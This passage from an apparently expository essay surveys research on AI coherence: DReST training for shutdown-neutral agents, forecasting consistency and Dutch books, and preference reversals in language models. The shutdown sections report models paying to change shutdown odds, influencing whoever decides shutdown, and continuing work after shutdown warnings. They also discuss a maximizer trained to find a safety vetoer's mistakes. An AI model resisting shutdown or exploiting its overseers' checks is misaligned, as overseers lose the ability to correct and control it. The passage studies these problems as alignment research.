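| A fair coin toss each time | 32.7 |
| Strict alternation, which would require memory | 32.9 |

Thornley and colleagues measure success in two ways. Write P(l) for the probability that a run has length l, and C for the value of the coins collected:

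usefulness = Σₗ P(l) · E(C | l) / max E(C | l)

neutrality = −Σₗ P(l) · log₂ P(l)

Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent can expect to collect, given the length it has chosen. Neutrality is the entropy of its choice of length. With two lengths, neutrality is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time.

Their theorem states that in any series of more than one run, every policy that maximizes expected return under DReST has the highest possible usefulness and neutrality. The discount multiplies the reward by a positive factor, so collecting more of the available coins always increases the return. Once the agent collects all it can, every length earns the same reward before the discount. Each repetition of a length lowers its reward, so the agent gains by shifting probability from the lengths it chooses more often to those it chooses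 less often, until all are equally likely.

Thornley and colleagues first tested DReST on agents that, like the toy trader, had separate adjustable numbers for each situation. The agents learned to press the button about half the time. The trainer doesn't need to know m exactly. When the researchers left out the division by m, neutrality still exceeded 0.5 as long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other.

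### New mazes and language models

Cullen and colleagues tested whether the gap would carry over to unfamiliar situations. They trained neural networks on 976 mazes and tested them on 200 others, none of which was a rotated, reflected or shifted copy of a training maze. They used two policy-gradient methods, PPO and A2C, which also train the agent to estimate values. The results are averages over five training runs:

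| Method and reward | Usefulness in training mazes | Usefulness in test mazes | Neutrality in training mazes | Neutrality in test mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary | 0.947 | 0.667 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.886 | 0.742 | 0.845 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary | 0.911 | 0.635 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.921 | 0.742 | 0.839 | 0.769 |

In the test mazes, the DReST agents were 11 percent more useful than ordinary agents when trained with PPO and about 17 percent more useful when trained with A2C (the paper reports 18). Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the agents from fitting the training mazes too closely. An agent would score 0.75 on neutrality if it chose one length 79 percent of the time and the other 21 percent.

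The gap carried over to the test mazes much better when the training mazes were more varied. The PPO agents trained for 20 million steps on only the 34 original designs had a neutrality of 0.52 in the test mazes. Adding rotated, reflected and shifted copies of those designs raised it to 0.81.

Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 written descriptions of similar choices. On 1,000 new descriptions with larger coins, the model scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality. It chose the best short run 564 times and the best long run the other 436 times. A copy trained on the ordinary reward chose the long run every time.

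These results show that outcome reward doesn't always produce complete preferences. But the ordinary reward pushed the agents toward a firm preference about run length, because longer runs often earned more reward.

### Paying to change the odds

A deployed agent's actions usually change the odds of an early shutdown rather than settle how long the agent will run. Thornley and colleagues therefore also need the principle that an agent with no preference between two outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. They compare an agent that violates this principle to a person who freely decides to settle a choice by tossing a coin, then pays to bias the coin, even though the person could have had the same odds for free.

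They prove that an agent that behaves this way follows a dominated strategy, and they expect training to teach capable agents to avoid such strategies. Their case for incomplete preferences therefore relies on its own coherence argument. DReST trains the agent only on choices between guaranteed outcomes, so offering it gambles would test whether it also avoids this inconsistency in situations that training didn't cover.

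In the first such test, Cullen and colleagues offered their language models a chance to influence the person who would decide when to shut them down. The model trained on the ordinary reward took it on 91 percent of prompts, and the DReST model took it on 47 percent. This is weak evidence, because a model that had learned to answer at random would take it on about 50 percent.

A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* describes a better test, with two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In one prompt, the model is drafting a speech for a mayor and can spend some of its effort on changing when shutdown is likely to come:

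| Option | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the odds alone | 60% | 4 | 9 | 6.0 |
| Change the odds | 30% | 3 | 8 | 6.5 |

Changing the odds raises the expected score but lowers the score for each length. An agent that maximizes its expected score would change them, while a neutral agent would not. Over 500 prompts, Qwen's average probability of changing the odds was 0.62 before DReST training and 0.30 afterward, while Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. The share of prompts on which the model was more likely than not to change the odds fell from 59 percent to 1 percent for Qwen, and from 53 percent to zero for Llama. Random answers can't explain these results, because both averages ended up well below one half.

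The researchers also tried prompts in which changing the odds either left the score unchanged or raised it for both lengths. Qwen was close to indifferent in the first case and favored changing the odds in the second, as the theory predicts. Llama was reluctant to change the odds even when doing so raised the score, so it may have learned a general aversion to interfering with shutdown. When changing the odds lowered the score, Qwen still chose to do so with a probability of 0.30, whereas a fully neutral agent never would. Training on outcomes without uncertainty therefore made choices between gambles only partly more consistent, and Llama's may have improved for the wrong reason.

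### A gap, indifference or a taste for variety

Random choice doesn't prove that an agent has a preferential gap, since an indifferent agent might also choose randomly. As with the egg and the album, we can distinguish the two by slightly improving one option and seeing whether the agent then consistently chooses it.

Thornley and colleagues apply this test to two of their mazes. In one, the agents chose a long run with a coin worth 2 over a long run with a coin worth 1, but chose at random between the better long run and a short run with a coin worth 1. In the other, they chose at random between a long run and a short run that each had a coin worth 1. Indifference could not explain all of these choices if one agent made them, but the researchers trained separate agents for each maze, so no single agent made them all. Cullen and colleagues' language model comes closer, because the same model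 kept choosing both lengths as the coin values varied from prompt to prompt.

Another explanation, though, is that DReST rewards variety. Suppose a woman picks fish or pasta at random every night, and keeps doing so when the shop starts selling better fish. Her behavior could mean that she has no preference about tonight's dinner, or that she firmly prefers a varied week.

The same is true of the DReST agent. Its choices in a single run reveal a preferential gap, but it is trained to maximize expected return over the whole series, and ranking series by expected return satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Maximizing this return also explains why the agent doesn't respond to better coins. Dividing by m gives the best coin available in a run of a given length the full reward, whether it is worth 4 or 400. An agent that always chose the long run would collect more coins but earn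 a lower return.

Whether the agent counts as coherent therefore depends on whether its options are single runs or whole series of runs. The two descriptions could lead to different predictions if the agent had a record of the lengths of its earlier runs. An agent pursuing variety would use the record to alternate between lengths, while one that merely lacked a preference would have no reason to stop choosing at random.

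Thornley says, however, that these agents' preferences are complete in deployment, because every realistic option is a gamble with some chance of each length. With some further assumptions, the agent ranks options by adding up the expected utility given each length, ignoring how likely each length is. If utility equals score, leaving the odds alone in the speech example is worth 4 + 9 = 13, and changing them is worth 3 + 8 = 11.

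This rule can rank any two gambles that allow the same lengths, but it can violate independence. Consider gambles F and G, and mix each of them half and half with a gamble H that always scores zero and gives each length an even chance:

| Gamble | Chance of a short run | Average score if short | Average score if long | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 90% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| G | 10% | 10 | 1 | 11 |
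| Half F, half H | 70% | 6.4 | 0 | 6.4 |
| Half G, half H | 30% | 1.7 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

The agent prefers G to F, but mixing both with H reverses the preference. So an agent trained to have preferential gaps between certain outcomes could have a complete ranking of the gambles it faces and still not be coherent in the von Neumann–Morgenstern sense.

### What neutrality costs

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that neutral agents give up too much. In the maze with coins worth 2 and 4, an ordinary agent collects 4, while a perfectly neutral one collects 3 on average. If the larger coin were worth 400, the ordinary agent would collect 400 and the neutral one 201 on average. The neutral agent would still have a usefulness of 1, because that measure compares it only with the best run of the same length. Thorstad compares this reasoning to a tax dodger's argument that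 people are richer if they don't pay, whether or not they are jailed, which ignores how paying affects the chance of jail.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. They expect agents that choose between gambles to be useful in the ordinary sense too, but have not yet tested this. Thorstad also doubts that resistance to shutdown is as hard to prevent as the proposal assumes. In one set of experiments, three leading models often kept working after a warning that they were about to be shut down, but other researchers found that telling the models how to comply eliminated the resistance.

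An ordinary reward of 4 for the long run and 2 for the short one favors pressing the button. A developer who used DReST and then went back to ordinary rewards should therefore expect the gap to shrink wherever the agent can get more reward by running longer.

### Absolute constraints

A designer might also want an agent to violate axioms other than completeness. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) proposes training agents that refuse certain acts, such as killing, however much good those acts would do. Such an agent first compares its options by how seriously it expects each to violate its duties, rounded so that very small risks count as zero. It uses expected value only to break ties.

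Barrington shows with an example that this agent doesn't maximize expected value. The agent is pointing a revolver at a woman named Amber, and only one of the revolver's 100 chambers is loaded. If it is the first chamber, firing kills her, but not firing lets many other people die. If it is any other chamber, firing only frightens her, and not firing does no harm. The agent would refuse to fire if it knew the first chamber was loaded, because killing is forbidden. It would also refuse if it knew that chamber was empty, because frightening her achieves nothing. But if it doesn't know, firing carries a 1 percent risk of killing her. If that risk rounds to zero, the two options tie on killing, and the agent fires because doing so could save lives.

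This violates the sure-thing principle, which is closely related to independence. Under this principle, an agent should choose an option if it would choose that option however the uncertainty turned out. Barrington replies that the agent isn't irrational by its own standards, because it doesn't judge acts by their outcomes alone.

One way to train such an agent is to penalize risk directly. Suppose a painkiller cures headaches but has a 50 percent chance of killing the patient. An ordinary trainer would reward each cure and heavily penalize each death, while Barrington's trainer would penalize every prescription, including those that work. The agent would then have no incentive to become an expected-value maximizer, because violating its duties would always lower its reward. Barrington thinks arguments that training produces coherence wrongly assume that rewards depend only on the value of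 outcomes.

This criticism is fair against a claim about all rewards, but it doesn't apply to training on outcomes alone. Two patients who recover equally well would earn the agent different scores if one treatment had been riskier, so someone has to judge the risk as well as the result. The agent's choices maximize expected reward if the outcome includes the risks it takes, but they violate the sure-thing principle if the outcome includes only what happens to the patients.

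Barrington's other design has two parts, a maximizer trained on ordinary rewards and a vetoer trained to block acts that are too risky. The maximizer can act only through the vetoer, so Barrington expects it to learn that forbidden acts are worthless. But it would learn this only about acts the vetoer recognizes as forbidden. A forbidden act the vetoer missed could still earn a high reward, so training would favor finding the vetoer's mistakes, much as it taught the Go adversary to find KataGo's.

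## Forecasters trained on outcomes and the consistency of their probabilities

Forecasting offers the strongest support for the general claim that training on outcomes removes inconsistency even where nobody checks for it. A forecaster gives the probability of an event, such as a candidate winning an election, and the trainer scores that probability once the result is known. The trainer never compares one forecast with another, yet common scoring rules still penalize forecasts that contradict each other.

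### How accuracy scores penalize a Dutch book

A forecaster who gives both rain and no rain a 60 percent chance would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Buying both guarantees a loss of 20 cents, but this happens only if someone offers both tickets. Scoring the forecasts for accuracy penalizes the same mistake even when nobody offers those bets.

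The squared-error score, or Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The table adds up the scores for both forecasts:

| Chance of rain | Chance of no rain | Total if it rains | Total if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 | 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |
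| 80% | 40% | 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 | 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.00 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 | 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 |

Forecasts of 50% and 50% score 0.02 better than 60% and 60%, whatever the weather turns out to be, and 70% and 30% score better than 80% and 40% by the same amount. In general, if the two forecasts add up to 1 + d, lowering each by d/2 improves the total score by d²/2.

To see why, we can plot each pair of forecasts as a point on a graph. The coherent pairs form a line from (1, 0), where it rains, to (0, 1), where it doesn't. The total score is the squared distance from the point to the end that matches what happens. If a point is not on the line, moving it to the nearest point on the line brings it closer to both ends.

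The same holds for any number of related events. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved, and Andrews restates, that a set of forecasts is safe from Dutch books if and only if some probability distribution fits all of them. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends a 2009 result by Predd and colleagues to show that if no distribution fits, the nearest coherent forecasts have a lower total squared error in every possible outcome.

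Squared error is also a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If an event has a chance t of happening, a forecast of p has an expected score of

(p − t)² + t(1 − t)

and only the first part depends on the forecast. The true chances of rain and no rain add up to 1, so a forecaster that gets both right is automatically consistent.

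In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, on about 7,000 questions drawn from the news, using five proper scoring rules as rewards. All five lowered the model's squared error on new questions, from 0.186 to between 0.165 and 0.173.

Their data also illustrate a gap in the argument, which is that the dominance result covers only forecasts that the trainer scores. Only 27 percent of the training questions had the answer yes, so a forecaster that knew nothing else would score best by answering 27 percent every time. Asked separately about an event and its negation, it would give 27 percent to both. A bettor could then buy a one-dollar ticket on each for a total of 54 cents and be sure to collect a dollar. Training would penalize this only if it also included the negated questions. Otherwise, the forecasts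 on those questions are like the swap that the toy trader never encountered in training.

### Measuring contradictions between forecasts

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built ten tests like those that Fluri and colleagues applied to chess engines. They took questions from prediction markets and news articles, generated logically related questions, and asked a model each one separately. For example, the model should give two wordings of a question the same probability, and it shouldn't give "A and B" a higher probability than A.

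They measure a contradiction by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. The trader deals with a market maker whose prices start at the forecasts and move as the trader buys. For an event with forecast p and its negation with forecast q, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Two forecasts that should total 100 percent score 0.041 if they are 60 and 60 percent, and 0.01 if they are 50 and 60 percent. Paleka and colleagues use 0.01 as the threshold for failing a test. Forecasts of 89 and 1 percent also miss 100 by 10 points, but they score 0.057 because the measure gives more weight to errors near certainty.

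OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the negation test on 58 percent of the pairs built from prediction-market questions and the rewording test on 56 percent. Among the models tested, those that contradicted themselves less generally forecast better. The correlation between the overall profit measure and squared error was 0.62 on the market questions and 0.49 on the news questions. For the negation test alone, the correlation was 0.60 on the market questions but −0.36 on the news questions.

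Paleka and colleagues also tried to make forecasts more consistent by asking GPT-4o-mini related questions and adjusting its answers to agree with each other. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the tests used for the adjustment, but they weren't reliably more consistent on the other tests or more accurate. A forecaster can pass several of the tests, including the negation test, by answering 50 percent to every question.

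### Training on outcomes alone

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of the general answer. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on about 52,000 questions, each written from a different news article. A typical question asked who would become prime minister of Ukraine by a certain date. The model gave its best guess and a probability q that the guess was right. A correct guess scored 2 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one scored −q². For any given guess, the expected score is highest when q equals the true chance that the guess is right. The researchers also added 2,000 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, which they scored by squared error.

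Nothing in the reward compared answers to different questions. Chandak and colleagues then ran Paleka's ten tests on questions about events as late as 2028. These are some of the average guaranteed profits:

| Test | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A and B" fits the chances of A and B | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% |
| If A implies B, A is no likelier than B | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% |
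| Two wordings get the same answer | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% |
| A and "not A" add up to 100 percent | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% |
| All ten tests | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% |

Contradictions fell by only 4 percent on a second measure, which is based on how far forecasts differ from what random sampling would produce. The paper's main text gives reductions of 44 and 19 percent, but its test-by-test results average to the smaller figures.

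These results partly support the general answer, because consistency improved on questions unlike the training questions and without a reward for it. But the overall improvement was small, and consistency got worse on the simplest test, negation, possibly because guesses on open-ended questions are usually wrong. In a smaller training run on such questions, the model was right only 22 percent of the time even after training. Giving low probabilities therefore earns more reward, and a model that carried this habit over to yes-or-no questions would give low probabilities to both an event and its negation. That would resemble the tiny network that learned to accept every trade because trading had earned reward in training.

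Dragonevskiy's experiments with a model of 1.5 billion parameters fit this explanation. Training it only to answer factual questions correctly raised its accuracy on new facts from 55 to 83 percent but didn't make it more consistent. A squared-error term that also scored negated statements reduced contradictions between statements and their negations. It did nothing for contradictions between two formats of the same question, a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English. The numbers are guaranteed profits per dollar staked:

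| Training | Statement and negation (median) | Two formats (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Correct answers only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Plus squared error, including negations | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Plus a penalty for Dutch books | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

Perfect forecasts would agree across formats, but an imperfect forecaster can make different mistakes in each. Training for accuracy therefore makes forecasts consistent only to the extent that it makes them accurate.

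### Rewarding consistency directly

The last row of the table shows the result of adding a direct penalty for the profit guaranteed by the best Dutch book. When Dragonevskiy used this penalty without the squared-error term, two of four training runs produced forecasts that were consistent but useless. Some models gave everything a 50 percent chance, while others gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but didn't match the facts. With both terms, eight of ten runs avoided this failure.

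Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, compared training with and without a reward for consistency. GPT-5.1 first searched the news and forecast each question together with several related ones. A smaller model then read all those forecasts and their reasoning, and revised each forecast. The researchers used supervised training rather than reinforcement learning to train the smaller model on squared error, consistency and closeness to the original forecasts, then repeated the training without the consistency term.

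They tested sets of events of which exactly one must happen, and ordered events such as winning by at least 1 percent and winning by at least 5 percent:

| Method | Squared error | Violations among exclusive events | Violations among ordered events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with the consistency term | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Training without it | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Averaging ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
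| Moving to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |

Training without the consistency term still removed about half of the violations among exclusive events and more than a third among ordered ones. But averaging ten forecasts without further training removed more of the violations among ordered events, so part of the gain from training on outcomes may come from reducing random error. The model also received the related questions together, which wouldn't happen if someone asked it a single question.

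The consistency term removed most of the remaining violations without a significant change in accuracy, so accuracy alone had not been enough to produce consistency in practice.

### Why next-word prediction gives no guarantee

Before training on outcomes, a language model learns to predict the next word of a text. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that this makes incoherence unavoidable. Suppose two events can't both happen. Asked about each event separately, a model gives the word "yes" a probability of 40 percent. Asked whether either will happen, it gives "yes" a probability of 80 percent. These probabilities are coherent. But if the model always outputs the more likely word, it answers "no" about each event and "yes" about whether either will happen, which is a contradiction.

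Choosing words at random according to their probabilities doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a model answers 60 or 70 percent equally often when asked about rain, and 40 or 30 percent equally often when asked about no rain. If someone asks the two questions separately, half the time the answers won't add up to 100 percent. Goldstein argues that the most likely statement about a probability differs from the probability itself.

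The argument assumes that the model's word probabilities are consistent with the meanings of sentences and that the model is uncertain which statements about likelihood are right. Training on squared error weakens the second assumption, because random variation in a forecast adds its variance to the expected squared error. In the rain example, the added variance is only 0.0025 per question, so training only weakly favors settling on one number. Goldstein also accepts that a model may avoid the problem within a single conversation, where it can consider its earlier answers.

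Dragonevskiy proves a related result about the text itself. Suppose half of a collection of text comes from an author who asserts some claim and half from one who denies it, and their writing styles differ slightly. A perfect next-word predictor might give the claim a 60 percent chance when asked in the first author's style and 40 percent when asked in the second's. A bettor could buy a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true for 40 cents, sell an identical one for 60, and keep 20 cents whether or not the claim is true. More text wouldn't help, because both numbers are correct predictions of what the authors would write. Scoring the forecasts on whether the claim is true would push them toward the same number.

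Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked each of 15 models 14 separate questions about a stock's return the next day. They then computed the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked that a bettor could make from each model's answers. This profit ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The rain forecaster with two 60 percent forecasts would lose 10 cents. The models' squared error varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216.

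GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs 95 percent of the time, so randomness was not the main cause of its contradictions. They almost disappeared when the researchers asked all 14 questions at once, which fits Goldstein's exception for single conversations. They increased when the request included the fact that the user's phone battery was at 70 percent.

Newer models can give very consistent probabilities even when asked for each one separately. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven models for the probability of a claim, and then for the probabilities needed to calculate it, such as the chance that a source is careful and the chance that the claim is true if so. The direct and calculated answers differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Goldstein's argument is compatible with gaps this small, since it rules out only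 perfect coherence. But these models have had many kinds of training, so we can't tell from these results how much of their consistency came from rewarding outcomes.

### Why preferences may be different

Forecasts on different questions are scored against the same facts. For example, the same day's weather settles both whether it will rain and whether it won't. True probabilities are always consistent with each other, so a trainer who scores an event and its negation equally often can score each forecast separately without ever rewarding inconsistency.

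No fact of this kind makes it correct to prefer apples to pears. A trainer can supply a standard by giving each option a fixed value, as with the toy trader's goods, and an agent that learns those values and chooses by them will be consistent. But a trainer can also reward each choice separately, and those rewards can form a circle. This happened when the toy trader's payments changed between episodes, and it would happen to a model rewarded for matching a judge's circular verdicts. The agent with the highest score would then have circular preferences. (Andrews proposes penalizing inconsistent preferences directly, which would supply the missing pressure but wouldn't determine which preferences the agent ends up with.)

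Preferences also differ from forecasts in cases that training never scores. A question about 2028 has a right answer even if no trainer scores it, so a model can become more consistent on such questions as it learns more about the world. But if three software libraries all pass the tests, learning more about the tests won't lead an agent to rank the libraries consistently.

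## Frontier models choosing between gambles and pricing them

Gambles with stated odds and payoffs are useful for testing preferences because the model has the information it needs to compare them. A coherent agent can prefer either a likely small prize or an unlikely large one, but it should rank the two gambles the same way whether it chooses between them or prices each one.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

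Suppose one bet has an 80 percent chance of paying $4, and another has a 20 percent chance of paying $16. Both pay $3.20 on average. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people often choose the safer bet in such a pair but ask for more money to sell the riskier one, a pattern known as preference reversal. Two years later, they found the same pattern among gamblers in Las Vegas.

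A preregistered experiment in May 2026 tested four then-current models for preference reversals: Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.5. It used 28 pairs of bets like these, plus eight pairs in which one bet was plainly better. For each pair, the model was asked which bet it preferred and what price it would sell each bet for. It answered these three questions in separate calls, without access to its other answers. With three prompt formats, two reasoning settings and ten repeats, this came to 25,920 calls across the four models.

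Write c for the share of calls in which a model chose the safer bet, and v for the share of price comparisons in which it priced the safer bet higher, counting a tie as half. Then

inconsistency = c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v

The term c(1 − v) covers choosing the safer bet but pricing the riskier one higher, and (1 − c)v covers choosing the riskier bet but pricing the safer one higher. Suppose a model chooses the safer bet 80 percent of the time. It prices the riskier bet higher 60 percent of the time, the safer bet higher 30 percent of the time, and the two equally 10 percent of the time. Counting each tie as half, v is 0.35, and the inconsistency is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59.

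These are the averages for the main prompt format:

| | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Total inconsistency | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chose the safer bet, priced the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier bet, priced the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Smallest inconsistency the answers allow | 34.2% | 27.1% |

Random answers would contradict each other 50 percent of the time, so the total alone doesn't rule them out. But they would also produce both kinds of contradiction equally often, whereas the models chose the safer bet more often than they priced it higher, by 29 percentage points at the lowest setting and 20 at the highest.

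The last row is the gap between c and v. Choices and prices disagree by at least this much, however one matches them. Chance inflates the gap, because ten random answers rarely split evenly. With ten repeats, pure guessing would give a gap of about 16 percent, well below either figure.

All four models were more consistent at the highest setting. Claude improved the most and GPT-5.5 the least. The models rarely contradicted themselves on the eight pairs where one bet was plainly better, so they could compare bets when probability and payoff didn't favor different bets.

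One explanation is that choosing draws attention to the chance of winning, while setting a price draws attention to the size of the prize, since both are amounts of money. Psychologists have proposed the same explanation for people. The models may also have learned the pattern from written accounts of the human experiments. The results fit both explanations.

### A loss of 60 cents a lap

Suppose a model prices the riskier bet at $3.60 and the safer one at $3.00, but prefers the safer one when it has to choose. Suppose also that it will buy a bet at the same price for which it would sell it. A trader can then take it through three trades:

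| Trade | Why the model accepts | Bet it now has | Money so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the riskier bet for $3.60 | That is its price | Riskier | −$3.60 |
| Swaps it for the safer bet | It prefers the safer bet | Safer | −$3.60 |
| Sells the safer bet for $3.00 | That is its price | None | −$0.60 |

The trader has both bets back and 60 cents more, and can start again.

The experiment asked only for selling prices, so it doesn't show that the models would make the first trade. If this model would pay no more than $2.90 for the riskier bet, it would gain 10 cents a lap. People often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, which psychologists call the endowment effect. This would give them some protection against losing money in such trades. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found a reversed endowment effect in language models, so models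 may lack that protection.

Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) exploited language models by building money pumps from their intransitive preferences and Dutch books from their incoherent probabilities, according to Andrews. As a remedy, they corrected the models' answers afterward, which leaves the models themselves unchanged.

### What separate calls can show

Separate calls show how a system behaves if it makes a new call to a model for each decision. A business might ask in one call which customer to phone first, and in another how much each customer is worth. Andrews and Sarkar likewise put their forecasting questions in separate sessions, to imitate questions from different users. A trader could run the money pump on such a system, because no call would include a record of the earlier trades.

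But separate calls can't show that a model would contradict itself if it saw both questions together. An agent that remembered paying $3.60 for one bet might refuse to accept $3.00 for the other. Contradictions between forecasts nearly disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar asked all their questions at once, and the same might happen with bets.

A contradiction between calls also doesn't mean the model was incoherent within any call. Suppose a model favors the safer bet in 60 percent of calls and the riskier one in the other 40 percent, and that its choices and prices always follow whichever bet it favors in that call. Each call is coherent, but the inconsistency rate between calls is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 48 percent, almost exactly the figure for the lowest reasoning setting. Chawla and colleagues found that mixtures of rankings often describe models' choices well.

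But a fixed mixture can't explain the May results, because it would make c and v equal, apart from chance, and produce both kinds of contradiction equally often. The mixture would have to change with the question, so that the model favored the safer bet more often when choosing than when setting a price. The difference hardly matters to a trader, because even a model with a fixed mixture would sometimes buy the riskier bet for $3.60 in one call, swap it for the safer bet in the next and sell that for $3.00 in a third.

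### Consistent choices within one kind of question

Models can look much more consistent when every question has the same form. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios. The models had to answer with a single letter and couldn't reason first. Buchanan and Foster then fitted each model's choices with the utility function

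V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the portfolio's expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation of the return, and β measures aversion to risk. All 12 models were risk averse, with β ranging from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B.

That difference is large enough to change decisions. Consider a cautious portfolio with an expected return of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 10, and a bold one with a return of 10 percent and a standard deviation of 30:

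| β | Value of the cautious portfolio | Value of the bold portfolio | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 4.6 | 7.0 | Bold |
| 0.011 | 3.6 | −1.0 | Cautious |

Every model favored a portfolio with a higher return and less risk whenever one was available. Their choices were also mostly transitive. Eleven models passed the transitivity test at least 95 percent of the time, and Claude 4.5 Haiku passed it 86 percent of the time.

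However, the way Buchanan and Foster presented the options had a strong effect. When both portfolios were identical, nine of the 12 models put nearly all their probability on one letter instead of splitting it evenly. Before testing transitivity, they removed this bias by asking each question in both orders and averaging the results. Asking only once could therefore produce more contradictions, at least when the options are close.

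Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others also changed the odds of a model choosing one of the original two over the other. On Buchanan and Foster's index, 1 means no change and 0.5 means the odds changed by a factor of three. The models' averages ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B. The third portfolio seldom reversed a clear preference, since odds of 1,000 to 1 can fall a lot before the choice changes.

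These results are compatible with the preference reversals, because Buchanan and Foster never asked for prices. A utility function that describes a model's choices in one kind of question can fail to describe its answers to another.

Tak and colleagues tested the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms more directly:

- For completeness, they asked each question twice with the options in opposite orders, and counted a violation if the model changed its choice or said it couldn't decide.
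- For transitivity, they compared three options in pairs, including moral choices such as whether to tell a lie that saves a life.
- For continuity, they offered a sure $20 or a gamble between $30 and $10, and raised the chance of $30 in steps of 5 percentage points. The model should switch to the gamble once and not switch back.
- For independence, they checked whether mixing the same third gamble into both options reversed the model's preference.

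Models that reasoned before answering violated the axioms less often than models that didn't. But in the tests of continuity and independence, the models were prompted to maximize their monetary gain. Passing those tests shows that a model can pursue a goal it was given, which is different from having coherent preferences of its own.

In other tests without such an instruction, Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched on still chose between a gamble and a sure sum almost entirely by average payoff. But it never gambled when the prompt asked it to act mildly afraid. Its answers to hypothetical offers are also hard to interpret. When asked to choose between $20 and $30, it wrote at length about whether an AI can want money, concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", and then chose the $30.

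### Longer reasoning is not more training

The fall from 48.4 to 30.7 percent came from changing the reasoning setting, which gives the same policy more computation and leaves the network's parameters unchanged. More training would produce a different policy. So although developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, the fall does not show that reinforcement learning makes them coherent.

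Even the effect of reasoning is hard to isolate, because each company decides what its reasoning settings change, and visible answers were nearly ten times longer on average at the highest setting. Longer answers can't fully explain the gain in consistency, since Gemini became more consistent while its visible answers got slightly shorter.

To measure the effect of training, a researcher would have to give the same questions to versions of one model from before, during and after reinforcement learning, with the same amount of reasoning each time. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) comes somewhat closer to this by testing ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and 3 models. Most satisfied transitivity, and the only violations came from versions that Meta had trained further for conversation. This counts somewhat against the idea that further training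 generally removes inconsistency, but training for conversation is very different from rewarding an agent for completing tasks.

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) compares older and newer models, and larger and smaller ones, on questions that psychologists designed for people. In one question, the model starts with a hypothetical $1,000 and chooses between a sure $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more. In a paired question, it starts with $2,000 and chooses between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. In both, the sure option leaves the model with $1,500, and the gamble leaves it with an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure option in the first question and gamble in the second, so their choices can't maximize the expected utility of the final amount.

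More advanced models answered questions about preferences more like people do. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of six questions, and Claude 3 Opus gave it to four. On questions about beliefs, more advanced models were more often right. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of ten correctly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten. Telling the models to act as rational investors made their answers only modestly more rational.

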